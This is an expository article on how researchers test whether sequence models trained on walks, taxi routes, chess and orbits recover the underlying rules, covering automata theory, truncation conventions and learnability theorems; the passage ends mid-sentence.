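# Testing whether sequence models recover the rules behind their training data

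## What it means to recover a process's rules

A sequence model, such as a language model, is a program that takes a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Researchers have also trained sequence models on chess games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, where the process behind the sequences is known: the rules of chess, the streets of a city, the law of gravity. The training data contain the sequences but not the rules, and researchers dispute whether a model still learns something like the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes one view that a network memorises "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols, and another that it builds a world model, an internal stand-in for the process that produced the sequences. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "world model" covers several different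 claims, and a test of one may not test another.

### Predicting the next token

The symbols are called tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in a game model it is usually a move or a square. The sequence so far is the prefix, and a sequence that may follow it is a continuation. For each prefix the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the two basic ways to generate output from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process.

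Training works on one position at a time. The network receives a prefix from the data and assigns a probability p to the token that actually came next. The error is −log p, the cross-entropy loss. Using natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The network receives neither a list of the tokens that could legally have come next nor a record of the process's state, so if it learns either, it does so as a by-product of prediction.

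The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns a prefix into probabilities. Some tests of world models use only the output probabilities, while others measure or change the activations.

### A walk on five positions

A small example makes the ideas exact. A walker stands on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at 1. At each step the walker moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays (S). L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5.

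| Position | after L | after R | after S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | illegal | 5 |

A sequence model trained on such walks receives strings of letters like RSRL, without position numbers. The position is the state of the process, meaning the facts that determine which continuations are possible. The walker is at 2 after R and also after RRL, so the same continuations are legal after both.

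The table is most of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the standard mathematical description of a process with finitely many states. A DFA has five parts, (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is the set of states, here the five positions plus a "reject" state. Σ is the set of tokens, {L, R, S}. The transition function δ gives the next state for each state and token, so δ(2, L) = 1 and δ(1, L) = reject. Every illegal token leads to the reject state, and no token leads out of it. The start state q₀ is position 1. F is the set of accepting states, here the five positions. The automaton's language is the set of token sequences that lead from q₀ to an accepting state. The walk's language includes RRL but not SLR.

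In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same description to a much larger process, taxi rides in Manhattan. Their street graph has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-directional street segments. Each sequence begins with an origin and a destination, and a ride may legally end only at its destination. The state is therefore the current intersection paired with the destination, which makes about 21 million states.

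### When two states are different

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow L, R and S. Checking only the next token therefore reveals no difference between them, but checking two tokens does. LL is legal from 3, where it takes the walker to 2 and then to 1, but illegal from 2, where the first L already leads to 1. RR separates 3 from 4 in the same way, and a single L or R identifies the two ends of the line. So for any two positions, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

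John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this observation into a general theorem in 1957. Take any language K and call two sequences s₁ and s₂ equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives the same verdict:

s₁ ~ s₂ if and only if, for every suffix x (including the empty one), s₁x ∈ K ⇔ s₂x ∈ K.

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a DFA can describe K if and only if this relation divides all sequences into finitely many classes, and the smallest such DFA has one state per class. The walk has six classes, one for each position and one for all illegal sequences. R and RRL are in the same class, but RR is in a different one because the suffix LL is legal after RR and illegal after R.

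The theorem matters for testing because it defines states by sequences alone, without reference to the line or the walker. A researcher who can query a model for its continuations can therefore test whether the model treats prefixes as the true states require, without examining the network's internals. Vafa and colleagues built their evaluation metrics on this idea. However, telling two states apart can require a long suffix. On a line of 1,000 positions, positions 500 and 501 allow the same continuations of fewer than 500 tokens, because no walk that short can run off either end.

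### Recovery and soundness

Write Legal(q) for the set of non-empty sequences that are legal from state q, and Gen(s) for the set of non-empty sequences that a model can generate after prefix s, with every token along the way having a probability above zero. Vafa and colleagues define recovery as follows. A model recovers a DFA if

Gen(s) = Legal(q), for every accepting state q and every prefix s that leads to q.

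The equality rules out two faults at once, illegal continuations that the model can generate and legal ones that it cannot. It leaves the probabilities themselves free. A model of the walk that gives S a probability of 90% at position 3, and L and R 5% each, does as well by this definition as one that gives each a third. Recovery concerns what can happen and is silent on how often. (Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice researchers count a token as possible only above some minimum probability, and the choice of that minimum brings problems of its own.)

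Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers the rules if and only if, after every legal prefix, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens. This condition looks much weaker than recovery, but the two are equivalent because a longer continuation is legal just when each of its tokens is legal in turn, and the model can generate it just when each has positive probability in turn. The condition rules out a model that confuses positions 2 and 3, although the legal next tokens are the same at both. Suppose a model generates the same continuations after R as after RR. Its next tokens at those two prefixes are all legal. But LL is legal after RR, so the model also generates LL after R. To do that, it must give L a positive probability after RL, when the walker is at position 1 and L is illegal.

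So a perfect next-token score over every legal prefix is enough to show that a model has recovered the rules, but a nearly perfect score is much weaker evidence. For example, a model that ignores the prefix and always gives L, R and S a probability of one third each can produce an illegal token only when the walker is at either end of the line. On a line of 1,000 positions, more than 99.9% of its sampled next tokens are legal, averaged evenly over the positions.

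Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a weaker property, soundness. A decoding policy m, such as greedy decoding, picks one token m(s) after each prefix s. If W(s) is the set of legal next tokens after s, the model is sound when m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal prefix s that has a legal next token. This definition does not require a DFA and applies to any process with a definite set of legal next tokens. Soundness depends on the decoding policy. On the five-position walk, a network that gives S 90% and L and R 5% each after every prefix is sound under greedy decoding, but under sampling it eventually steps off the end of the line.

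A model that always outputs S illustrates the difference between the two properties. Staying is legal at every position, so the model never breaks a rule and is sound. But its output does not depend on its input, so it contains no information about position. After every prefix it can generate only S, SSS and other strings of S, so recovery fails at every state. Of the 35 legal four-step walks from position 1, for example, it produces only SSSS.

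Balogh and Jelasity justify settling for soundness by citing results in learning theory that rule out learning the complete language from samples in general, while sound generation remains possible under reasonable assumptions. Their tests can show that a model breaks the rules, but a model that passed them could still be as trivial as always-S.

Both definitions are all-or-nothing. In *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, Laufer and Kleinberg propose a graded definition for DFAs with two thresholds, ε and δ. A model's behaviour may differ by at most ε between prefixes that lead to the same state. Between prefixes that lead to different states, the probability it puts on the suffixes that the automaton treats differently must differ by at least δ. The always-S model behaves the same after every prefix, including R and RRL, so it meets the ε condition perfectly but fails the δ condition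 for any δ above zero.

### Four claims behind one phrase

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. At least four claims go by the same name:

1. The model's outputs conform to the rules.
2. The model's activations encode the state, so that a small separate model, a probe, can read the state from them.
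3. The model uses that encoding, so that changing the encoded state changes the output to match.
4. The state carries over to new tasks: given a few examples of a new quantity that depends on the state, the model generalises according to the state.

Legal output does not imply an encoded state. Always-S is one example, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a less artificial one, a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They see little use in calling that a model of the game, and so they place their definition inside the network. Some simple function, a linear one for instance, must map the activations to a simplified state of the world. They also ask that no equally simple function get the same state directly from the input. The five-position walk shows why they bother. After any legal prefix the position is 1, plus the number of Rs, minus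 the number of Ls. A linear probe could compute that from the raw tokens, so finding the position in a trained network's activations would say very little about what the network had learned. (In Othello, a board game that many of these studies use, the colours of the discs are not a linear function of the moves, which makes it a better test.)

A model may also encode a state without using it. For example, a network could keep the walker's position in one half of its activations and compute the next token entirely from the other half. A probe on the first half would score perfectly. Li and colleagues offer this as a theoretical possibility, but Balogh and Jelasity found something close to it in most of their chess models, where the board that a probe could read was largely unrelated to the moves the model chose.

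Two groups examined the taxi model and reached conclusions that seem opposed. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on random walks through Manhattan. Its top choice of next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. Yet for half of the states they tested, the model did not allow the same continuations after two routes to the same state, and a street map reconstructed from its output contained streets with physically impossible orientations. They concluded that their models were very far from recovering the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the random-walk model's activations, from which they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the encoded position to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its goal. For 99.3% of the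 intersections they could test, the model's next move reached the goal from the new position in at least one ride. They traced the illegal turns to moments when the signal for the true position weakens and the representation of a wrong intersection becomes dominant.

Both results can be true. The model fails by the definition of recovery, yet its activations contain a faithful map that it uses. But the newer work weakens the inference that a model with incoherent output has an incoherent internal map.

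The remaining test is whether the state transfers to new tasks, which Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat as the real mark of a world model. In the walk, a tester could randomly label each of the five positions 0 or 1, train the model further on a few labelled prefixes, look at the labels it predicts for other prefixes, and repeat with new random labels. If the model generalises by position, it gives R and RRL the same label every time but often gives R and RR different labels. The paper describes a transformer trained on simulated orbits, which accurately predicted the paths of planets even in solar systems it had not seen. When the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor and implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense.

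### Failures in unfamiliar situations

These distinctions matter when a model is given prefixes unlike those in its training data. A model that tracks the state correctly should handle any legal prefix, while one that relies on correlations typical of the training data may fail on unusual prefixes, even if it performs equally well on ordinary test data. Someone who only wants legal moves in ordinary games might reasonably ignore the distinctions.

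Vafa and colleagues showed how large the difference can be by adding detours. Their model trained on shortest routes produced valid rides 99% of the time without detours. When they gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of valid rides fell to 66%, and at a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The model trained on random walks, which are far more varied, still produced valid rides 51% of the time at a 75% chance.

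Chess gives a similar result. Balogh and Jelasity trained a model on 16 million human games, and well over 99% of its moves were legal in games like those in its training set. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, it made an illegal move in 11% of games that began from openings in the training data, and in half of games that began after 60 random legal moves, 30 by each side.

A model with a faithful internal map can still fail in this way. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal dropped most sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. These conditions held in 0.1% of states in rides like the training data and 5.4% of states in the rides that produced the incoherent street map.

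## Which strings a model counts as generating

Researchers test for recovery by comparing the strings a model can generate with the strings the rules allow. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking, every model can generate every string and fails the test whenever the rules forbid any string. Researchers therefore adopt a convention for which tokens count as possible after each prefix, and the same model can pass under one reasonable convention and fail under another.

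The usual conventions set a condition on each token rather than a minimum probability for the whole string, because strings become less probable as they get longer. A perfect model of the five-position walk might give each move a probability of 1/3 at the middle positions. Any particular 100-step walk that stays in those positions then has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. A whole-string cut-off low enough to admit that walk would also admit short illegal strings that the model almost never produces.

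### Rules for cutting off unlikely tokens

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, give a formula that covers all the usual conventions. Let T be a truncation rule, and let C(y) be the set of tokens that it admits after the prefix y. The generated language, which they call the truncated support, is

Gen_T = { w₁…w_N : wₙ₊₁ ∈ C(w₁…wₙ) for every n from 0 to N − 1, and END ∈ C(w₁…w_N) }.

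The formula requires the rule to admit each token in turn and then END, the special token a language model outputs to stop. Vafa and colleagues use a similar formula without the END condition, because their automata accept every legal prefix, including unfinished taxi rides.

The conventions differ only in how they choose C(y):

- A minimum probability admits every token whose probability is above a fixed number ε. Vafa and colleagues use 0.01.
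- Top-k admits the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, admits the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p admits every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Bhattamishra and colleagues use 0.05, so if the top token has a probability of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.03.
- Greedy choice is top-k with k = 1.

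Suppose a network trained on the five-position walk gives L, R and S a third each at positions 2, 3 and 4. At position 1 it gives R and S 0.49 each, which leaves 0.02 for the illegal L. At position 5 it gives L and S 0.4995 each and the illegal R 0.001. If each rule breaks ties alphabetically, the results are:

| Convention | Illegal moves admitted | Legal moves left out | Recovers the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
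| Minimum probability 0.01 | L at 1 | none | no |
| Minimum probability 0.05 | none | none | yes |
| Top-k, k = 2 | none | S at 2, 3 and 4 | no |
| Top-k, k = 3 | L at 1, R at 5 | none | no |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | none | none | yes |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | L at 1 | none | no |
| Min-p, 0.05 | none | none | yes |
| Greedy | none | all but one at each position | no, but it is sound |

With a threshold of 0.01, the model can generate L as its first move, which is illegal. With a threshold of 0.05, it recovers the rules exactly. Both verdicts have some merit. Under ordinary sampling, the walker steps off the line on one visit in 50 to position 1, which is a real fault. But the illegal move is far less probable than any legal one, so the network clearly distinguishes position 1 from the middle positions. No value of k gives the right answer, because some positions allow two moves and others three.

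The example is easy because every legal move has a probability of at least a third. Suppose instead that the walkers in the training data seldom turned back, so that L made up only 2% of moves at position 3. A network that matched the data perfectly at that position would give the legal L a probability of 0.02. The network in the example gives the illegal L at position 1 the same probability, so no threshold could separate the two moves. A threshold can identify legal moves only if the background distribution, meaning how often each legal move occurs in the data, keeps their probabilities well above zero.

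Large vocabularies create the opposite problem, in which truncation hides frequent errors. If 1,000 illegal tokens each have a probability of 0.0005, half of the tokens the model samples are illegal, but a threshold of 0.01 excludes them all and the generated language appears to contain no errors. Top-p truncation can also hide illegal tokens with a total probability of up to 1 − p at every step. In some cases, though, truncation excludes little. When Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled strings without truncation from transformers trained on six small artificial languages, about 99.5% of the strings fell inside the truncated support.

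### From legal steps to legal strings

A small chance of an illegal step matters more in longer strings. If each step is legal with probability 0.99, given that the earlier steps were, a 100-step string is wholly legal with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 99% of such strings to be wholly legal, each step must be legal with probability of about 0.9999. Rounding can hide this difference. A per-step score of 99.5% appears as 1.00 in a table with two decimals, but at that rate a 100-step string has only a 61% chance of being wholly legal.

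The calculation assumes the same risk of error at every step, but real errors may cluster. Next-token tests score each position of a legal test string separately, so an average accuracy of 99% on 100-step strings could mean one error in every string, or errors at all 100 steps of one string in 100.

The two measures can diverge widely, as they did for the taxi models. All of the models scored 100%, after rounding, on legal next turns, and at least 95% of their complete rides were legal on trips like those in the training data. Vafa and colleagues then drew origins and destinations at random. On these trips, at least one turn was illegal in 20% of rides for the model trained on random walks, 25% for the one trained on shortest routes, and 35% for the one trained on shortest routes under simulated traffic. These trips were less familiar to the models, so compounding errors explain only part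 of the gap between the two measures.

Truncation with a threshold of 0.05 prevents the example network from generating the illegal L, so its strings are legal at any length. The generated language a tester reports therefore depends on both the network and the decoding rule, and sampling from the same network without that rule may produce many more errors.

### Dead ends

Truncation can also leave a model with no way to continue or finish. With a minimum probability of 0.4, the example network has no admissible move at positions 2, 3 and 4, so its walk stops there, although the rules allow three ways to continue. Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most probable token, so they can cause this only in combination with another constraint.

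In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) prompted GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for a real number from 0 up to but not including 1. At each step they kept its 200 most probable tokens, then discarded any that did not fit the format, "0." followed by digits. After "0." the model could produce any digit. If that digit was 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the model could then stop. After any other digit, none of the 200 tokens fitted the format, not even the end token, so generation failed. This happened with a probability of about 0.43. The model's generated language therefore contained only five strings, 0.1 to 0.5, and always choosing the most probable remaining token reduced it to 0.5.

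A programmer can remove dead ends by forbidding every token that leads directly to one, and repeating the step if new dead ends appear. Iturbide and colleagues prove that such a step does not change which strings the model can finish. It does change their probabilities. In the GPT-2 example, the 0.43 is redistributed among the five remaining numbers. The repair doesn't affect a test that compares only finished strings, but it changes the result of a test that looks one token ahead, because before the repair the rule admits digits that lead to dead ends. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore interpret admissible tokens under the condition that generation ends with probability one, which ensures that every admissible token has at least one finite completion.

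A model can also keep generating because the truncation rule always excludes the end token. Iturbide and colleagues prompted a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, using its recommended top-p of 0.8 and temperature of 0.7. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Truncation almost always removed the end token, so the model could finish fewer than 100 strings. When the researchers tried to learn an automaton for its language, they got the empty language.

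Counting unfinished prefixes as well as complete strings avoids the empty result, but also includes prefixes that the model may never complete. The set still depends on the sampling settings as much as on the network. In 3,000 samples with the recommended settings, this Qwen3 model produced only 6.28e-1, which is poor evidence that the network represents only one number between 0 and 1.

### Does the choice of threshold decide the result?

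Nothing in a street map singles out 0.01, so a critic can object that a model fails only because the tester picked an unlucky number. Vafa and colleagues answered by repeating their taxi tests with other thresholds. One score, compression, is the share of cases in which the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Another, distinction recall, starts from continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from another, and gives the share that the model also allows after a route to the first but not after a route to the second. A perfect model scores 1 on both. The model trained on random walks scored as follows:

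| Minimum probability | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, almost every string counts as possible, so prefixes appear to allow the same continuations even when they lead to different states. Compression is then nearly perfect, but distinction is very poor. Raising the threshold improves distinction but worsens compression. Top-k and top-p did not make the model score well on both measures either. Its best result with those rules, from top-p with p = 0.999, was a compression score of 0.73 and a distinction recall of 1.00.

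This is a good reply to the claim that the failure is an artefact of the 0.01 threshold, but it does not settle how large the failure is. The model fails the compression test in 54% of cases at 0.01 but in only 21% at 0.0001, where it still separates different states almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues report no results between 0.0001 and 0.000001, the range in which the two scores cross. The evidence is firmer for the model trained on shortest routes, whose distinction recall was no higher than 0.30 under any of the rules.

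Some of the compression failures may occur because token probabilities lie close to the threshold. Suppose a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another route to the same state. A threshold of 0.01 counts the turn as possible only after the first route, even though the model behaves almost identically after both. The compression test samples 30 complete continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any token in them falls below the threshold after the other route. Changing the threshold does not help much, because other tokens then lie close to the new threshold.

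A tester can avoid setting a threshold by checking only the move the model outputs. In Balogh and Jelasity's test, for example, an adversary plays legal moves until the model makes an illegal one. This method misses an illegal move with a probability of 0.49 if a legal move has 0.51.

### Comparing probabilities instead of sets

The other way to avoid near misses is to compare the probabilities directly. The experiments in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) do this with automata that attach a probability to each transition. The researchers generated 2,100 such automata at random, sampled 20,000 strings for each dataset and trained 15,000 networks on the results. They then estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each automaton's distribution P and the network's distribution M:

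KL(P‖M) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)), summed over all strings x.

The divergence needs no cut-off and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But it mostly reflects how often the legal moves occur, rather than whether the network allows illegal ones. Suppose the true walker chooses evenly among the legal moves. With natural logarithms, the example network's illegal 2% at position 1 gives a divergence of 0.02 for that step. A network that gives S 90% and L and R 5% each at position 3 has a much worse divergence of 0.93 there, although all three moves are legal.

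Laufer and Kleinberg also work with probabilities, but they keep the automaton's states in the definition. A model (ε, δ)-matches a DFA if its predictions differ by at most ε between prefixes that lead to the same state, and by at least δ between prefixes that lead to different states, on the suffixes that the automaton treats differently. (This ε is a tolerance for differences, unlike the minimum probability above.) They make the definition precise with the Myhill-Nerode divergence, which measures how well a model distinguishes valid suffixes from invalid ones. They have in mind rules that people want language models to follow, such as obeying grammatical constraints or avoiding toxic text, where it matters how much probability a model puts on violations.

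In the walk example, the prefixes R and RR lead to positions 2 and 3. Among suffixes of two tokens, the automaton treats only LL differently after these prefixes. The example network gives LL a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111 after RR and 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.007 after R. The gap is 0.104, compared with 0.111 for a network that never makes the illegal move. The flaw therefore lowers the score slightly, whereas a minimum probability threshold treated it as either a complete failure or no failure. The near miss from the taxi example also has little effect, because 0.011 and 0.009 differ by only 0.002.

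The definition still needs two numbers, ε and δ, and a researcher has no more principled way to choose them than to choose 0.01. The researcher can, however, report the smallest ε and the largest δ that a model achieves instead of a pass or a fail. The largest δ depends on the maximum suffix length the tester allows. With suffixes of fewer than 500 tokens, even a perfect model shows no gap between positions 500 and 501 on the line of 1,000. A tolerance can also hide real disagreements. If a legal move has a probability of 0.03 after one route and almost zero after another, the two routes still pass at ε = 0.05.

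Closeness is also a problem when the states must be inferred from the model itself. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) classifies this kind of similarity as a tolerance relation, which is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. Suppose L has a probability of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46 after three prefixes, and the tolerance is 0.1. The first prefix matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third, so the prefixes cannot be sorted consistently into states. Laufer and Kleinberg avoid this problem because the known DFA supplies the states. Without one, a researcher can sort the probabilities into fixed bins, which restores transitivity but again separates nearly equal values, such as 0.009 and 0.011, that fall on either side of a boundary.

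## What training data can reveal about the rules

The rules of a process determine which sequences are legal, but not how often each one occurs. Whoever builds a training set must set these frequencies by choosing a background distribution, and that choice limits what a model can learn from the data. Whoever tests the model makes a similar choice, which determines how much each error counts.

### Legal moves that never occur

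Suppose that every walker on the five-position line heads straight for position 5 and stays there. Every training sequence is then RRRR followed by a run of S, and L never appears. On a second line where the rules forbid L everywhere, walkers with the same habit would produce the same sequences, so no learning method could tell the two lines apart, however much data it had. The data, rather than the network, would cause a model that predicts the sequences perfectly to fail the test for recovery, because the model would give L a probability of zero at position 3, where L is legal on the original line.

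Expert games pose a milder version of the problem. Strong chess players almost never give away a queen, and they never move a bishop like a knight. Only the bishop move is illegal, but both moves have a probability close to zero in the data, so a model minimises its loss by predicting this for both. The model could still learn the difference from other positions in which the same queen move is good, but its loss barely depends on whether it does. This is one reason researchers also train taxi, Othello and chess models on random legal sequences.

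In random sequences, a move's absence is evidence that it is illegal. If every legal move has at least a 1% chance of being played whenever its position comes up, the chance that a given legal move never occurs in 1,000 visits is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A move that is still missing after 1,000 visits is therefore almost certainly illegal. But if experts play some legal move only once in 100,000 visits, it has about a 99% chance of being missing from 1,000 visits in their games.

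### Which prefixes a test examines

A test score averages over states, so the tester has to decide how to weight them. For example, in a walk of 100 tokens, the walker who heads straight for position 5 chooses one token at each of positions 1 to 4 and the other 96 at position 5. A model that goes wrong only at position 1 scores 99% if every token counts equally and 80% if every position does. A model that goes wrong only at position 5 scores 4% by token and also 80% by position. The score by token measures how often the model is right in ordinary use, and the score by position measures how much of the rule table it has right.

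Vafa and colleagues average their compression and distinction scores over states drawn uniformly. Uniform weighting can make a model that ignores its prefix look better than it is, as on the line of 1,000 positions. Their own example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns of height n until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. When n is 1,000, more than 99% of possible boards have no full column, so a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 cannot make an illegal move on them.

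Boards drawn uniformly have columns of very different heights, which players choosing at random would almost never produce. In random play the columns rise together, and at least one is full for roughly the last 300 of the 7,000 moves, or about 4% of the game. Only 0.7% of uniformly drawn boards have a full column, so ordinary play is the harder test for this model. For the random-walk taxi model, ordinary rides are the easier test, because the conditions under which Beckmann and colleagues found its position signal weakest were far rarer in those rides than in the ones used to produce the incoherent street map.

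Drawing states uniformly also does not determine which prefix leads to each state. A walker can reach position 2 by R alone or by a 40-token detour, and a model may handle one prefix but not the other.

### Learning a language from examples alone

Suppose instead that the data leave nothing out, so that every legal sequence turns up sooner or later. E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 whether a learner could then work out the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set out the premises:

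- The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite.
- An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and presents its strings one at a time. It may choose any order, as long as every string of K appears eventually.
- The adversary never presents a string from outside K, and never tells the learner whether a guess is right.
- After each string the learner names a candidate. It identifies K in the limit if, from some step onwards, every guess is right. It need not know that it has reached that step.

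Gold proved that, for some quite simple families of languages, no learner can eventually identify every language in the family from valid examples alone. One such family is the regular languages (those that finite automata describe). Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain the difficulty with sequences of evenly spaced integers, but the argument also works for walks on a line of unknown length. Suppose the candidates are the lines with 2, 3, 4 and more positions, and an endless line with a left end but no right end. Every legal walk on a short line is also legal on a longer one.

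Suppose some learner could identify all of these. The adversary first presents walks on the two-position line. The learner must eventually guess "two positions", or it would fail when that is the right answer. The adversary then presents walks on the three-position line until the learner guesses "three positions", and continues with longer lines in the same way. At each stage, the adversary includes every walk on the current line up to some length, and it increases that length each time. It therefore eventually presents every walk on the endless line. But the learner guesses a finite line infinitely often, so it fails to identify the endless one.

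Legal examples can show that a guess is too small, but never that it is too large. A learner that first guesses that the line is endless will never meet a counterexample, even if the line has five positions. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of candidate rules allow a learner to identify the right one from legal examples, and they are very limited. They include every finite collection, but even then no fixed number of examples is always enough. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", an adversary choosing the examples can present any number of even-length strings before showing an odd one.

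### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had the learner output a string at each step instead of naming a language. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, every output belongs to K and is not among the examples so far. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages. For the lines of unknown length, this is easy: the learner notes the furthest position that any example walk has reached and outputs a new walk that does not go past it, which is legal however long the line is.

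The general case is harder, because sometimes no new string belongs to all the candidates that fit the examples. The algorithm works through the list in order, and at step t it considers the first t candidates:

1. It discards every candidate that lacks one of the examples.
2. Among the rest, it calls a candidate critical if every surviving candidate earlier in the list contains it. The critical candidates are therefore nested, each inside the one before.
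3. It outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that does not contain K lacks some string of K, and the algorithm discards that candidate when the string appears. Once K is critical, the last critical candidate is either K or a part of K, so every output is legal.

The algorithm thus avoids errors by choosing languages that may be too small, and the part of K that its outputs come from may become ever thinner. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, and recovering the rules requires both.

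Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that no algorithm can achieve both validity and full breadth for most collections of languages. Their result covers a large class of models, including next-token predictors, and holds even if the examples are drawn independently at random rather than chosen by an adversary. In the example of lines of unknown length, a generator that eventually produced exactly the unseen walks on the true line would identify the line, which is impossible by Gold's argument. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that validity with full breadth is possible for every countable collection if the learner receives illegal strings labelled as illegal, but ordinary next-token training does not provide such labels.

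Partial breadth is possible without them. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put all strings in a fixed order and count how many of the first n strings of K the generator outputs before the adversary presents them. The lower density is the fraction that the generator can sustain as n grows:

lower density = lim inf (n → ∞) of |D ∩ K[n]| / n,

where K[n] is the first n strings of K and D is the set of legal strings that the generator output first. Their algorithm guaranteed a density of 1/8. They raised this to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), which is the best that any deterministic algorithm can guarantee. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, gave a simpler proof, and showed that a randomised algorithm can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary fixes its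 order without seeing the outputs.

The ceiling of 1/2 is little evidence of ignorance of the rules, because it applies even to a generator that knows K. The adversary can take half of the strings in K by always presenting the first one that neither side has used. A measure closer to recovery is the share of K that the learner could go on to produce if it stopped learning at a given step. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that no algorithm can keep this share above a positive minimum for every countable collection, but an algorithm can repeatedly bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

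Some of these results also allow for incomplete data, like the walks that never contain L. Generation is still possible for every countable collection when the adversary leaves out legal strings, as long as infinitely many still appear. But the guaranteed breadth shrinks in proportion. If the strings that appear have lower density α in K, the best density a deterministic algorithm can guarantee is α/2.

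### From the theorems to a trained network

Gold's theorem concerns a single learner that must succeed on every language in an infinite collection, whatever order the examples come in, so it does not rule out success on a particular language. A program that always answers "five positions" identifies the five-position walk immediately, though it fails on every other line. A network could likewise have an inductive bias that suits street maps or board games. There are also only finitely many automata with a fixed set of tokens and at most a given number of states, so the theorem does not apply to a learner given such a limit.

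The positive theorem does not guarantee that a trained network generates valid strings either. Its algorithm compares explicit candidate languages, whereas training adjusts weights to fit frequencies. The theorem's guarantee also holds only "in the limit", with no bound on when errors stop, so it is compatible with errors throughout any training run of practical length.

Both theorems leave out frequencies, which are the main thing a sequence model learns. Random draws do not help in the setting of Kalavasis and colleagues because the distribution may give a legal string any positive probability, however small. The learner therefore can never determine whether a missing string is illegal or just rare. Training on random legal moves removes much of this doubt, because each legal move has a substantial probability whenever its state comes up.

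Linguists and psychologists have also disagreed about what Gold's theorem establishes about how children learn language. Johnson (2004) recounts how the theorem became part of the case for innate knowledge of language, on the ground that children learn without information about which sentences are wrong.

### What optimal prediction requires

Even a network with unlimited data, which predicts as well as anything could, need not distinguish all the states in the rules. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define the distinctions that it does need. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every future:

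h ~ h′ if and only if P(future = f | past = h) = P(future = f | past = h′), for every f.

This is the Myhill-Nerode relation with probabilities in place of legality. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the complete history does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states, apart from histories with a total probability of zero. The causal states therefore need the least memory, which the paper measures as the entropy of the current state. If a walker on the five-position line chooses evenly among the legal moves, the causal states are the five positions and the memory is 2.30 bits. (The proofs assume an infinite past and statistics that do not change over time. Games have a definite start, but the same definition works for finite prefixes.)

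Causal states match the states of the smallest automaton for the rules under two conditions. Every legal move must have a positive probability, so that histories with different legal continuations also have different futures. And the probabilities must depend only on the state. Random legal play meets both conditions, but other background distributions can break either one:

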